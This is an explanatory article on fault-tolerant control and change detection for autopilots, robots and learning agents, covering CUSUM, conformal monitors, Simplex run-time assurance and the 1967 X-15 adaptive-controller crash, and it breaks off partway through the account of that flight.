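# When an agent should abandon its trained policy after the world changes

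## Policies, faults and the four possible responses

Autopilots, driverless cars, robots and software agents all follow a rule that turns what they observe into what they do. Somebody wrote or trained that rule for particular conditions, such as a working machine, familiar surroundings and a known task. When those conditions stop holding, the rule may still work, work badly or do harm, and the question is whether to keep following it. Control engineers have studied this question since the late 1970s under the name fault-tolerant control, with aircraft as their main example. Machine learning researchers study much the same problem under the name distribution shift.

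On 12 April 1977, one of the elevators of Delta Air Lines Flight 1080, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, jammed at 19 degrees up. Elevators are the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up and down. The pilot did not know about the jam, only that the aircraft no longer responded to its controls in the usual way. Drawing on experience, he found a new way to use the controls that still worked, and landed safely. Jiang (2005), in *Fault-tolerant Control Systems*, an overview of the field, names this flight as one of two that spurred engineers to automate what the pilot had done. The other was American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10 whose crew had about 15 seconds to react before it crashed in May 1979.

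A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions. Control engineers call it a controller. The *plant* is whatever the policy controls, such as an aircraft or a robot's body. Sensors measure the plant, and actuators (motors, valves, rudders) carry out the policy's commands. *Feedback* means that the measurements return to the policy, so each action depends on the result of the last one. A *fault* is an unplanned change in a sensor, an actuator or the plant itself. *A Survey on Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems* (2020) distinguishes faults from disturbances, such as gusts, which designers expect and filter out, and from failures, after which a component cannot do its job at all and has to be shut off. *Distribution shift* is a broader term for any difference between the conditions an agent was trained or designed for and those it now faces. It can be caused by a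 fault, snow or a new assignment.

### What can change

Four things can change under a policy: the sensors, the actuators, the dynamics of the plant or its surroundings, and the task. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar division a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

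p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift occurs when the process behind at least one factor changes. The first factor covers the state in which an episode starts. A bad sensor changes the second factor, altered dynamics change the fourth, and a new task changes the fifth. An actuator fault changes the third if *a* stands for the movement the hardware made, or the fourth if *a* stands for the command it received. The agent's own learning does not count as a shift, and neither does variety that the old process already produced. For example, when obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, scenes can look very different without any shift, but a shift occurs if the obstacles start moving two cells per step. Wibowo and colleagues mapped published experiments and found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism or in the way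 hardware and software carry out the policy, which leaves a gap in the evidence on sensor and actuator faults.

The trouble for an agent is that it sees symptoms, and one symptom can have any of the four causes. Take a warehouse cart whose controller receives a single number z, the measured speed as a fraction of the speed the job requires. Normally z is 1. One morning it drops to 0.5. Perhaps the speed sensor reads half the true speed. Perhaps the motor delivers half its usual force, or a flat tyre has doubled the drag. Or perhaps nothing has broken and the depot now wants the cart to go twice as fast. Write c for the sensor's scale, b for the motor's strength, u for the command, k for the drag and r for the required speed. At steady speed

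z = c·b·u / (k·r)

and halving c, halving b, doubling k or doubling r all give 0.5.

A simple feedback controller responds the same way in all four cases, by raising the command until z returns to 1. This restores the right speed with the weak motor and with the flat tyre, though with the flat tyre the motor pushes twice as hard as before. It is also the correct response to the new task, provided the motor has enough spare power. With the bad sensor, the cart ends up travelling at twice the requested speed even though z reads 1.

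Watching the cart accelerate helps a little. If its mass m has not changed, then

m · dz/dt = (c·b/r) · u − k·z

and the time the cart takes to settle depends on the drag alone; doubling the drag halves it. The other three causes stay tangled however cleverly the cart drives, because c, b and r appear only in the combination c·b/r. Separating them takes information from somewhere else: a second speed sensor, a force gauge on the motor, a message from the depot.

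A real change can also produce no symptom. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left of a scene with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70 percent of the time in both periods, so the observations alone show neither change until the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. Wibowo and colleagues consider recovering an unknown cause from such data an open research problem.

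### Designing for the fault in advance, or changing after it

In *passive fault-tolerant control*, engineers list the faults they can foresee, design one controller to cope with all of them, and then leave it unchanged. This applies robust control, which aims to guarantee that the controlled system stays stable for every plant in a given set. In a standard version that Jiang describes, a diagonal matrix has one entry per actuator, a zero marks a failed actuator, and the designer looks for a single controller that keeps the system stable for any combination of zeros. The set can also include partial losses. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) treats an actuator's lost effectiveness as uncertainty about the inputs to a drone's model, and reports better fault tolerance in simulation than with two other controllers.

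The guarantee covers only the faults in F. For unanticipated failures, Jiang writes, "nothing can be said about the behavior of the system". A controller that must tolerate every fault in F is also conservative even when nothing is wrong. For instance, it may take longer to settle after each correction.

*Active fault-tolerant control* changes the controller after a fault. It usually has three parts: a scheme that detects and diagnoses the fault, a mechanism that decides what to change, and a controller designed to be changed. The scheme detects faults using the *residual*, the difference between what a model of the healthy system predicts and what the sensors measure. Methods that estimate the system's state detect faults quickly but often give too little detail to redesign the controller. Estimating the system's physical parameters provides that detail. The new controller may come from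 a stored collection, which covers only the kinds of fault its designers prepared for, or be calculated on the spot, which takes time. The whole process must finish before the system is beyond recovery, and acting on a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than leaving the fault undiagnosed.

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own parameters from measured errors while it runs, often without a separate diagnosis. Unlike robust control, adaptive control can in principle work without bounds on what may vary, but it assumes that the model has the right form and only its parameter values are wrong. If the cart's sensor breaks and the controller can adjust only its estimate of the drag, it will wrongly adjust that estimate.

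It also needs informative data, and good control tends to produce uninformative data. For example, data from a cart moving at constant speed contain almost no information about its dynamics. In the simulations in *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025), the adaptive controller was the slowest of three to converge on the true fault because its inputs varied too little. It took about 60 percent longer to detect the milder of two faults than a controller designed to choose informative inputs did. More varied inputs would have sped up detection but worsened control. When the fault was severe, even the fixed controller detected it quickly, because the fault itself disturbed the system.

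*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) found a similar advantage from deliberate probing on a simulated Mars satellite. When the satellite ran only its ordinary control law, the diagnosis was wrong more than 45 percent of the time, even with a long record of observations. Small test inputs cut the errors rapidly, and in the one trial shown in detail they hardly disturbed the satellite's pointing. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) found the same pattern in robot perception. Every method found severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the one that chose informative movements identified the mild ones.

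### How the two approaches compare

Jin Jiang and X. Yu published a comparison of active and passive designs in 2012. *Passive and Active FTC Comparison for Polytopic LPV Systems* (Rotondo, Nejjari and Puig, 2013) describes it as covering both principle and practice, and as examining the advantages and limitations of each design on an aircraft control system. *Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (2019), a spacecraft paper that cites the comparison, explains why the designs differ. A passive controller must be acceptable both for the healthy system and under every listed fault, and when few controllers meet all these requirements, only conservative choices remain. An active design avoids that restriction but depends heavily on its fault diagnosis.

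Rotondo and colleagues quantified this trade-off using a simulated two-wheeled robot with a fault that lowered its drag coefficient from the normal 11 kg/m. They represented the required behaviour as a circle in the plane that engineers use to describe how fast and how smoothly a system settles. A smaller circle is a stricter requirement. For each circle, they determined how far the drag could fall before each design failed the requirement, and how large an error in the estimated drag the active design could tolerate when the true value was 5 kg/m.

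| Radius of the circle | Lowest drag, passive design | Lowest drag, active design | Error the active design tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0 kg/m | 0 kg/m | 210% |
| 6.5 | 3.8 kg/m | 0 kg/m | 130% |
| 4.5 | 7 kg/m | 0 kg/m | 80% |
| 1.5 | 10.6 kg/m | 0 kg/m | 6% |
| 0.5 | 11 kg/m | 0 kg/m | 0.6% |

Under the loosest requirement, the passive and active designs tolerate the same fault, and the passive one needs no diagnosis. Under the strictest, the passive design tolerates no fault, while the active one can tolerate a complete loss of drag, but only if its estimate is almost exact. *Active fault tolerant control for twin wind turbine subject to asymmetric fault* (2021) reports a similar difference. Its passive design was limited to faults below 8 percent, while its active design handled much larger ones.

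Both results make active control look better than it is, because neither study had to estimate the fault. Rotondo and colleagues took the true drag and added random noise instead of building a fault estimator, and the wind-turbine study left estimation out. Jiang calls real-time diagnosis the bottleneck of any active system. Saied, Lussier and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test in *Active versus passive fault-tolerant control of a redundant multirotor UAV*, putting diagnosis and both kinds of controller on a real eight-rotor drone. Their robust controller handled rotor failures without any detector, and their active one shared out the commands among the healthy rotors.

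### Keep, adapt, fall back or escalate

Faced with a possible change, an agent can keep its policy, adapt it, switch to a fallback policy, or escalate.

The best reason to keep the policy is that doing so doesn't depend on an alarm or a diagnosis, either of which could be late or wrong. Feedback already compensates for a good deal of change, and a robust design compensates for more. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) describes a controller that uses the same parameters whether one, two or three rotors have failed, and proposes it as a "Plan B" for when fault information is wrong or takes too long to arrive.

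Adapting can recover performance that every fixed design gives up. It is also the response most likely to handle a fault nobody anticipated, because it works from the plant as it is now.

A *fallback policy* is a simpler and better-understood policy that takes over when the main one is no longer trusted. Its great advantage is that nobody has to identify the cause of the trouble first, as long as the system is still in the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. Jiang gives the example of a nuclear reactor whose shutdown rods hang from electromagnets. If the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the reactor without any diagnosis. He similarly advises using a damaged machine's remaining actuators to reach a safe state rather than to complete the mission.

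*Escalation* means reporting the problem to a person or another system and handing over some or all of the decision. Others may have information that the agent's sensors cannot supply, as the depot does in the cart example. If the task itself may have changed, the people who set it can say whether it has.

Each of these responses needs something in reserve, whether a spare control surface, unused motor power or a person with time to think. In *Fault-tolerant Control System Design and Analysis*, Jiang (2003) says that a system with a fault should sacrifice redundancy first and then performance, while keeping its integrity throughout.

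Hybrid designs combine these responses. They keep a robust controller in charge during the diagnosis and adapt once they have a reliable answer. Engineers call this "buying time". In one such framework that Jiang describes, the system stays stable whatever the diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis improves performance. In a related method called "safe parking", the controller holds a faulty system at a temporary resting point until it can return to normal operation. The time available for diagnosis depends on the plant and on what it was doing when the fault struck. Faults spread more slowly through slow systems, which leaves longer to diagnose them. A warehouse cart can stop and wait for a reply from the depot, but an airliner in flight can't stop until it reaches a runway.

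## How much evidence justifies a switch

Even in a healthy machine the residual is never zero, because sensors are noisy, gusts come and go, and no model fits perfectly. An agent that changed its policy at every surprise would never settle on one, but if it waited until it was certain, its fallback might no longer work. Statisticians have worked out how quickly a detector can find a change for a given rate of false alarms. Whether an alarm should lead to a switch is a separate question, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how long the fallback stays usable.

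### Adding up the evidence

The oldest detectors test one measurement at a time. The control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced for quality control in the 1920s and 1930s raise an alarm when a measurement falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that this method is simple but can be very slow to find small changes, because it ignores earlier measurements. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a rule that adds up the evidence across measurements, called CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

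The rule needs two probability distributions, f₀ for the residuals of a healthy system and f₁ for the residuals after the change. For each new residual x, the detector computes the log-likelihood ratio

log L(x) = log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

which is positive if x is more probable after the change than before it, and negative if it is less probable. A running total W starts at zero and follows

W ← max(0, W + log L(x))

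The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. Without the reset at zero, a long period before any change would push W far below zero, and evidence of a real change would first have to make up the deficit.

Suppose the residuals have a variance of 1, and the change moves their mean from 0 to 1. Then log L(x) = x − 0.5. If the residuals are 0.2, −0.6, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1, W takes the values 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9.

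After the change, the average value of log L(x) is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of f₁ from f₀, written D. It is the average amount of evidence per observation, in units called nats. For residuals with a variance of 1 whose mean shifts by μ, D = μ²/2. Before the change, the average value of log L(x) is negative, so W keeps falling back to zero.

The average time between false alarms is therefore at least e^h observations, and the average delay in finding a real change is about h/D. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become rare, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is the shortest possible at any false-alarm rate. In the worst case, the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable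 data. For CUSUM, this is a moment when W is zero.

Setting h = ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, gives at most one false alarm per million samples on average. The delays are then roughly as follows:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Evidence per sample, in nats | Delay in samples | Delay at 10 samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.7 seconds |
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 2.8 seconds |
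| 0.5 | 0.125 | 110 | 11 seconds |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,760 | 4.6 minutes |

Halving the shift quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds much less, because it raises the threshold h by only 2.3, which is under five more samples for a shift of one standard deviation. This reduction matters for large fleets. At ten samples a second, a detector that averages one false alarm per million samples has one about every 28 hours, so a fleet of a thousand vehicles could have about 36 an hour.

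*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to a language model's text to find where the model starts making things up. It estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 nats of evidence, seven times as much as a sample in the one-standard-deviation example.

### From an alarm to a decision

The probability that an alarm signals a real change depends on how common changes are. If false alarms occur once per million samples and real changes once per ten million, there are ten false alarms for every true one, so a given alarm has about a 9 percent chance of being real.

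Whether 9 percent is enough depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the world has changed, A the loss that switching avoids if it has, and C the loss that switching causes if it has not. Switching is better than staying when

p · A > (1 − p) · C

or equivalently when p > C / (A + C). If the avoided loss is 50 times the caused loss, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. An agent in that position should switch on the alarm just described, even though ten out of eleven such alarms are false. If the ratio is 2 to 1, the threshold is 33 percent and the agent should wait for more evidence.

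The agent can also track p directly. In a method that Veeravalli and Banerjee trace to Albert Shiryaev, the designer first estimates ρ, the probability that a change happens at any given step if none has happened yet. At each step p rises to p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ, and the new observation then turns it into

p̃ · L(x) / (p̃ · L(x) + 1 − p̃)

If p̃ is 1 percent and the suspected shift is one standard deviation, a single residual of 2.5 raises the probability to about 7 percent, which is above the 2 percent threshold but far below the 33 percent one.

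Nobody knows ρ, the rate of rare faults, precisely, but a tenfold error in it changes the evidence required by only about 2.3 nats. Raising the threshold from 2 percent to 33 percent requires about 3.2 nats more evidence, which takes six or seven samples to gather for a shift of one standard deviation and about 26 for a shift of half that. The size of the shift usually affects the delay more than the exact odds or stakes do.

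Whatever broke the main policy may have broken the fallback too, so the fallback often won't work equally well in both worlds, although we have assumed so far that it does. Suppose that after a change, keeping the main policy loses 50 units and switching to a working fallback loses nothing, while a needless switch loses 1. The agent should then switch once the probability of a change exceeds 2 percent. If the change has damaged the fallback so that using it loses 40 units, switching avoids a loss of only 10, and the threshold rises to 9 percent. If the fallback loses 48 units, the threshold is 33 percent. If it loses 50, the agent has no reason to switch, even when it is certain the world has changed.

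Usually the agent doesn't know whether the fallback is damaged. If a change has an even chance of making the fallback as bad as the main policy, the expected loss avoided is 25 units and the threshold is about 4 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, the threshold rises to 17 percent. Finding out whether the fallback is damaged can therefore be more useful than gathering further evidence of the change, which is one argument for deliberately testing a damaged aircraft.

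### Switching while the fallback still works

The rule above compares switching now with never switching, but an agent can usually also take one more sample and then decide. Waiting does little harm as long as the fallback will still work after the next sample. Control engineers have based a family of designs, called *run-time assurance*, on this condition. The best known is the *Simplex architecture*.

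A Simplex system has a high-performance controller with no proof of safety, a simple safety controller with such a proof, and a decision module that chooses between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

The proof depends on the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the agent can still be kept safe. A state can satisfy every safety constraint and still lie outside this set. For example, a cart one metre from a wall has not hit anything, but it may be moving too fast to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule that shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one time step. The agent switches as soon as the state leaves this smaller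 set.

A warehouse cart moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so it must start braking no later than 2.2 metres from the wall. The module needs only the cart's position and speed to apply this rule, not a probability that the world has changed.

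If a cart brakes only after a CUSUM alarm, and a fault shifts the residuals by one standard deviation, the cart travels 5.6 metres during the 2.8-second detection delay. The fault therefore has to occur at least 7.6 metres from the wall for the cart to stop in time. For a shift half that size, the cart travels 22 metres before the alarm. An agent that waits until it is certain can lose its fallback in the meantime, so at the edge of the recoverable set it has to decide using its current value of p.

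The guarantee has an important gap for damaged machines. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the brakes work at half strength, the cart needs 4 metres to stop. A decision module that still relies on the old figure starts braking 2.2 metres from the wall, and the cart hits it at about 1.3 metres per second. The damage has shrunk the recoverable set, but the module cannot detect this. A faulty position sensor could also defeat the module. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors for the two controllers, so that they share fewer ways of failing.

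Designers also have to find the recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews the options. Formulas worked out in advance, which look one control period ahead, take almost no time to check but can be overcautious. Other methods do more of the proof while the system runs. For example, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the safety controller with checks at run time. Its neural networks prevented collisions among groups of simulated F-16s despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. Such checks could in principle account for damage, but only if the model that predicts the aircraft's motion includes it.

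### Switching back

In the traditional Simplex design, the safety controller never gives back control once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This is safe but often wasteful. The design in that paper retrains the main controller after it proposes an unsafe action and can later return control to it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also lets the decision module switch back once the system is safe and stable.

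Switching back creates a new danger. If the same threshold governs both directions, noise near the threshold can make the system flip back and forth many times a second. This can be unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. Consider a system with two state variables, x and y, that should both return to zero, and two controllers that produce the following motions:

Controller 1: x′ = −x + 10y, y′ = −100x − y

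Controller 2: x′ = −x + 100y, y′ = −10x − y

Here x′ and y′ are rates of change per second. Under either controller alone, the state spirals in to zero, but controller 1 stretches the spiral along the y-axis and controller 2 stretches it along the x-axis. If the state starts at x = 1, y = 0 under controller 1, y is about −3 a quarter turn later. If the agent then switches to controller 2, x is about −9 after another quarter turn. The two quarter turns together take a tenth of a second, so if this switching pattern continues, the state grows ninefold every tenth of a second.

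There are two standard remedies. *Hysteresis* uses separate thresholds for leaving and returning. The cart might brake 2.2 metres from the wall but give control back only when it has 4 metres of clear space, or an agent might switch when the probability of change reaches 2 percent and return when it falls below 0.5 percent. The dead zone of an adaptive controller, a band of small errors that it ignores, similarly stops it from reacting to noise. *Dwell time* is the minimum time the system must spend under one controller before switching again. In the example, either controller can temporarily magnify the state by at most a factor of √10, while the state shrinks by a factor of e each second. Waiting more than ln √10 ≈ 1.15 seconds between switches therefore guarantees that the state shrinks overall.

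The minimum wait should apply only to switching back from the fallback. If the agent also had to wait before switching to it, the state might leave the recoverable set before the fallback took over. In the example, with the wait only on the return, the fallback has to offset the magnification of both controllers, which doubles its minimum stay to about 2.3 seconds.

### When the assumptions fail

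CUSUM's guarantees assume that the designer knows the distributions before and after the change, that the change is sudden, and that observations are independent. Real faults can violate all of these assumptions.

The distribution after the change is the hardest to know, because it depends on what breaks. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation adds x − 0.5 at each step. If the true shift is 0.5, the average step is zero, and W reaches 13.8 only through random fluctuation, which takes around 200 samples instead of 110. If the true shift is 0.3, the total tends downwards even after the change, and the delay is thousands of samples. Lorden's solution was to try every possible starting time and size of shift, and use the combination that fits the data best. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, for a broad family of distributions this is asymptotically as fast as knowing the size in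 advance. But it requires storing the full history of the data, or at least a long window of it, while CUSUM stores only one number.

Conformal methods need no model of either distribution. They score each observation by how unusual it is and rank that score among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The detector acts like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the ranks are uneven. Without a change, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the gambler's wealth is a martingale. The probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of going off falsely, however long the detector runs.

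This guarantee is stricter than CUSUM's, under which a false alarm is certain to happen eventually. But *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) shows that under such a lifetime limit, the detection delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even for a detector given the distributions before and after it. Earlier conformal detectors did much worse, because they lost money on bets while nothing was happening and had to win it back after the change. One of them took a median of 24 observations to find a shift of one standard deviation that was there from the start, and 216 when 4,000 normal observations came first. The paper's detector divides the initial money among many gamblers, one starting at each step, so that some still have their full stake when the change comes. After 4,000 normal observations, it found 90 percent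 of the shifts within 72 observations, while the older detector needed 245 to find as many.

In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that a conformal detector can also match CUSUM's detection delay for a given average time to a false alarm, γ. When the distributions before and after the change are unknown, the detector's delay approaches ln γ / D, provided that the change comes late enough for it to have learned what normal data look like. Older conformal detectors could take a time proportional to √γ. When γ is a million, √γ is 1,000 and ln γ is 13.8.

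A detector that responds to any change will also respond to harmless ones, where switching avoids no loss. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, the inputs change but the predictions stay reliable. WATCH runs one monitor on the inputs alone and another on the inputs and outcomes together. When the first detects a mild shift, the second adapts by reweighting the old data, and raises an alarm only if the reweighting fails. If only the second monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, for example because of a new strain of bacteria. On three datasets, WATCH detected harmful changes of this sort after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked the model's errors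 directly.

Gradual drift also weakens the case for quick detection, because the shift can grow large before a detector has enough evidence. If the mean of the residuals rises by 0.01 standard deviations per sample, even a detector given the slope needs about 94 samples to gather 13.8 nats, and by then the shift has reached almost a full standard deviation. The theory of Liu and colleagues doesn't cover drift, although their detector also did well on it in experiments. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) designed a detector for drift from one robot run to the next, such as a camera that slowly degrades. They warn against watching performance alone, because a bolt can loosen for a long time without any effect and then fall out. Their detector trains a neural network to distinguish recent runs from older ones, and treats correct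 guesses as evidence of drift. With a false-alarm limit of 1 percent, it needs at least 13 guesses to raise an alarm, and more if any are wrong. Engineers can use it to decide when a fleet needs retraining, but detecting failures within a single run requires other methods.

Luo and colleagues count a whole run as one observation because measurements within a run resemble each other, and ten similar readings are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of long sums triples, and a CUSUM that assumes independence and is set to give one false alarm per million samples gives roughly one per thousand. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version that restores the false-alarm guarantee by comparing each observation with what the previous ones predict, but it requires a model of the dependence.

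*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting models that predict 96 steps ahead, adapt to their own errors, and use a conformal monitor on the same errors. Two successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are dependent. In a simulation where nothing changed, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the monitor's guarantee for a fixed model but left far fewer observations.

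Adaptation also caused the opposite error. The adapting model adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. A monitor that watches only the adapted policy can therefore miss the change. The frozen copy also gives the agent a baseline for judging its adaptation. When Han and colleagues made that comparison under realistic feedback delays, the frozen model forecast better than the adapting one in 29 of 30 cases.

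## The X-15 crash of 1967: an adaptive controller and ignored warnings

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up over the California desert, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. NASA and the Air Force flew three X-15s between 1959 and 1968 to study very fast and very high flight. Adams was flying the third, X-15-3, the only one with an adaptive controller, the MH-96. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues re-examined the crash for NASA in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014) and noted that no other aerospace accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA had a practical interest in the case because the adaptive controller of its Space Launch System rocket borrows ideas from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. Ground control had warnings for almost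 three minutes before Adams reported a spin, and engineers have disagreed about how much the controller was to blame.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

A controller's *gain* is how far it moves a control surface for a given error. In pitch and roll, the MH-96 calculated the error as the difference between the aircraft's measured rate of rotation and the rate the pilot had asked for, which was smoothed by a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.

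The best gain depends on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, which ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot on X-15 flights. As this pressure rises, the tail surfaces push harder. With a gain that suits thin air, each correction in dense air therefore overshoots, first one way and then the other, and the aircraft starts to oscillate. The *critical gain* is the gain at which the control loop is on the verge of instability. Many controllers avoid exceeding it by measuring speed and height and looking up a gain in a table. The MH-96 instead raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate and then held it near that point, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971).

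Thompson and Welsh (1970), in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the steps. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the loop would oscillate if the gain were too high. A rectifier turned them into a voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation, and a device called the gain changer compared this voltage with a fixed reference. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as

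y = |G·δ| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G is the filter and k is the reference. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. If the tail surfaces become twice as effective, the oscillation appears at half the gain, so the product of gain and effectiveness stays roughly constant and the aircraft responds in the same way at any speed.

This rule assumes that oscillation near the chosen frequency shows how close the loop is to instability. But the signal, like the warehouse cart's speed reading, can have several causes. Turbulence, vibration, stick movements and electrical noise all contain some energy near that frequency, so they made the gain changer lower the gain even when the loop was stable. In quiet flight, the gain drifted too high because slack in the X-15's control linkages kept small movements from reaching the tail, so no oscillation appeared.

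Large, slow commands could also push the electronics to their limits and hide the oscillation. The gain then rose past the critical value until the tail surfaces were swinging as fast as their actuators could drive them, 26 degrees per second. This self-sustaining oscillation, called a *limit cycle*, was especially dangerous on the X-15 because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll. NASA reports two flights on which pitch commands used up all the available movement and the pilot briefly lost control in roll.

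### Why pilots liked it

The MH-96 flew 65 times and had only two persistent failures. Joseph Walker took X-15-3 to 354,200 feet in August 1963, which NASA (2013) lists as the programme's altitude record. Pilots valued the controller most above the atmosphere and during re-entry. It could hold the aircraft's attitude automatically, and it let the pilot use one stick for both the tail surfaces and the small rockets that turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to work. Its high gain also damped oscillations before the air thickened. In the 1971 report, an X-15 pilot writes that the controller "unburdened the pilot" and left him time to check his instruments and even go "sightseeing".

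The MH-96 also worked well when the aircraft changed. In a simulator, engineers altered the X-15's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. On real flights, the controller worked with wing-tip pods and with half an inch of heat-resistant coating on one side of the tail.

For the rest of the flight, pilots rated the aircraft about as easy to handle as the two X-15s with fixed gains. Thompson and Welsh concluded that adaptive control had not substantially improved handling overall, and they reported that pilots had mixed feelings about it. One complaint was that the system removed familiar cues. Because it held whatever attitude the pilot had last commanded, the nose no longer dropped as the aircraft slowed, and the stick felt the same at every speed. The aircraft felt "completely solid" until the pilot lost control. Thompson and Welsh attribute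 this to the way the system interpreted stick movements, not to the adaptive gain. Still, the effect resembles the one Han and colleagues found in forecasting models, where successful compensation removed the evidence of a change.

### Flight 3-65

The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* for the day lists eight purposes, among them measuring sunlight, collecting micrometeorites and testing insulation for the Saturn rocket. One item was a moving probe in the right wing-tip pod, which had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Managers did not consider such equipment critical to the flight, so they had not required anyone to test it under flight conditions. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what followed:

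| Minutes and seconds after launch | In the aircraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | At about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system | All telemetry turns erratic, and its height and speed disagree with radar |
| 1:21 | Adams reports malfunction lights for the inertial computer and instruments | The flight controller acknowledges the report |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment and banks too far; the nose starts to drift right | An engineer sees unusually large control movements and reports a control problem |
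| 2:19 | The pitch and roll dampers disengage | The flight controller acknowledges this, and 17 seconds later tells Adams he looks "real good" |
| 2:43 | Adams starts a precise tracking task | The flight controller reports that he is over the top |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to a separate stick that fires the rockets directly | |
| 3:18 | The nose keeps swinging | The flight controller says he is a little high but in "real good shape" |
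| 3:32 | Adams says the aircraft seems "squirrelly" | |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin | Two seconds later, the flight controller asks him to retract the experiment and turn on the camera |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin, upside down in a 45-degree dive | |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle | |
| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up | |

Electrical noise from the arcing reached the MH-96's filter, and the gain changer lowered the gain as it would for an oscillation. In the lower atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the designers had also used the gain as a sign of altitude, since a high gain normally meant thin air. The system switched the rockets on when the average gain reached the 90 percent level and off when it fell to 60 percent. This hysteresis did not protect against a false reading, so the noise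 kept the gain low and the rockets stayed off for most of the time above the atmosphere.

Adams had no warning light to show when the rockets were off. Thompson and Welsh found that each time he began a scheduled manoeuvre, the rockets had just come back on, so the aircraft responded as usual. Each manoeuvre was in effect a test of the controls, and it gave a misleadingly good result because the fault was intermittent.

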